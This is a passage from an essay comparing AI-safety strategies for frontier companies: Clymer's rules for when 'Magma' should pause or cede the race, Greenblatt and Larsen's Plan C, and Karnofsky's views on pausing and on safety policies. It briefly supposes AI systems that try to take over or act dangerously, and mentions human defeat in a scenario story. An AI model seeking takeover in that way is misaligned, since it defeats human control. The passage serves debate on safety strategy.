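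One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the politics were less convincing. The reader argued that governments might not connect AI with relations with China at all, and that they would probably take over the AI companies if they came to believe in superintelligence. The reader also doubted that a deal with China could coexist with private ownership of such powerful technology. If the reader is right, the government might replace a company's leaders and end their careful plan at any stage.

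A company in the less favourable world of Plan C can still work towards a deal. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest using AI to develop ways of verifying an agreement and to produce demonstrations of danger that make governments more willing to act. These resemble the evidence and methods that Karnofsky wanted Magma to share, but they have a more definite purpose, which is to gain time that the company can't get by itself.

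### If the company isn't ahead

Clymer gives Magma three rules for choosing between his end points. If a coordinated pause might succeed, Magma should always choose it. If not, and Magma is unlikely to fall decisively behind, it should aim to automate its research. If it is likely to fall decisively behind, it should let others overtake it and spend far more on safety. He holds the last two rules weakly.

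The case for giving up the race depends on timing. Suppose Magma is six months behind a reckless leader that will soon run its research without people. The leader may soon become so powerful, or so unsafe, that nobody can influence it. Magma's money, chips and staff can then make a difference for only a few months, and trying to catch up would waste them.

Stopping may also make Magma's warnings more believable. If Magma keeps building AI while asking the government to slow the leader down, officials may suspect that it just wants to catch up. Greenblatt calls this kind of sacrifice "self-immolation".

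In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris reaches a similar conclusion about research. He thinks that when an irresponsible company leads, responsible companies behind it should perhaps concentrate on safety research the leader can adopt, rather than on the risks from their own products.

One of Clymer's readers guessed there was perhaps a 15% chance that the other important players would listen if the leading company shut down because its own AI had done something extremely dangerous, and it showed people the evidence. The reader thought they would ignore a company that wasn't in the lead. Another reader replied that Magma shouldn't simply close, since it could do more by spending all its remaining assets on safety.

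The two comments show a difficulty with Clymer's advice. He asks for the sacrifice from a company that is falling behind, but a sacrifice by the leader would attract more attention. A trailing company could probably help more through its research than its example, and the research helps only if the leader uses it. Greenblatt and Larsen think competitors might well not use it, but they say companies should be cautious about this argument because it gives them a convenient reason to keep racing. They doubt that chief executives would ever accept being overtaken, but think that in hindsight it might look like the obviously moral choice.

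### Karnofsky on pausing

Karnofsky later moved away from a plan for a single company. In the June 2023 playbook, he argued that pursuing his four kinds of work was about as much of a plan as people needed for the time being. He acknowledged that one of these, building AI companies that are both successful and careful, was highly controversial, and that many of his readers assumed it did more harm than good. Unlike Clymer, he didn't say which work should come first.

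In October 2023, he wrote in *We're Not Ready* that the world would pause AI development if it were all up to him. He was less sure about a partial pause, which would stop some developers and not others.

By July 2025 he worked at Anthropic. He told 80,000 Hours that if the company withdrew, he imagined its rivals saying "This is awesome!" because they would have a better chance of winning and could hire more of the people who want to work at the frontier. He thought that even if everyone with his concerns left the field, the small delay wouldn't be worth the harm.

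He also rejects the moral argument that a company should refuse to race even if its refusal changes nothing. He accepts that argument for problems such as littering, where everyone would be better off if people who think alike all behaved well. He thinks it doesn't apply to AI because other developers' decisions have little connection with his.

Asked what would make him stop, he said no particular level of capability would. If there were a strong case that an AI wasn't trying to take over and would do more good than harm, he would see no reason to pause, however capable it was. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would stop and do safety research. Between those cases, he would consider what a pause could achieve. It might persuade governments and other companies to act, or they might dismiss it and carry on. He stressed that he was speaking for himself,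 not for Anthropic.

This is compatible with his advice to Magma, which has no competitors as close as Anthropic's. But a developer will probably find itself in the uncertain middle, as OpenBrain's committee did, and DeepCent did carry on after the vote. By Karnofsky's test, OpenBrain might therefore have been right to keep going, even though doing so leads to human defeat in the story. The test also relies on a political guess by people who would profit from deciding that a pause is pointless.

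His prediction about rivals is harder to judge now. Several AI company leaders publicly supported a slowdown in September 2026, so a joint pause may be more popular than he expected. Their support is only weak evidence of how they would respond if one company stopped alone.

The same question arises in the safety policies that Karnofsky helped to develop with METR in 2023. METR's original materials let a company continue if its rivals were going ahead with equally capable models and equally poor protections, as long as it was open about what it was doing. Many people still read the policies as promises to stop whenever a company's protections were inadequate, regardless of its competitors, but Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that this was never the intention. He wanted the policies to push companies to improve their protections, and to give regulators something to build on.

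The critics' reading was still understandable, because Anthropic's earlier policy could have required a pause. Williams and Freund explain that the 2026 version makes some of the stronger measures depend on competitors. It doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing alone while equally advanced rivals continue.
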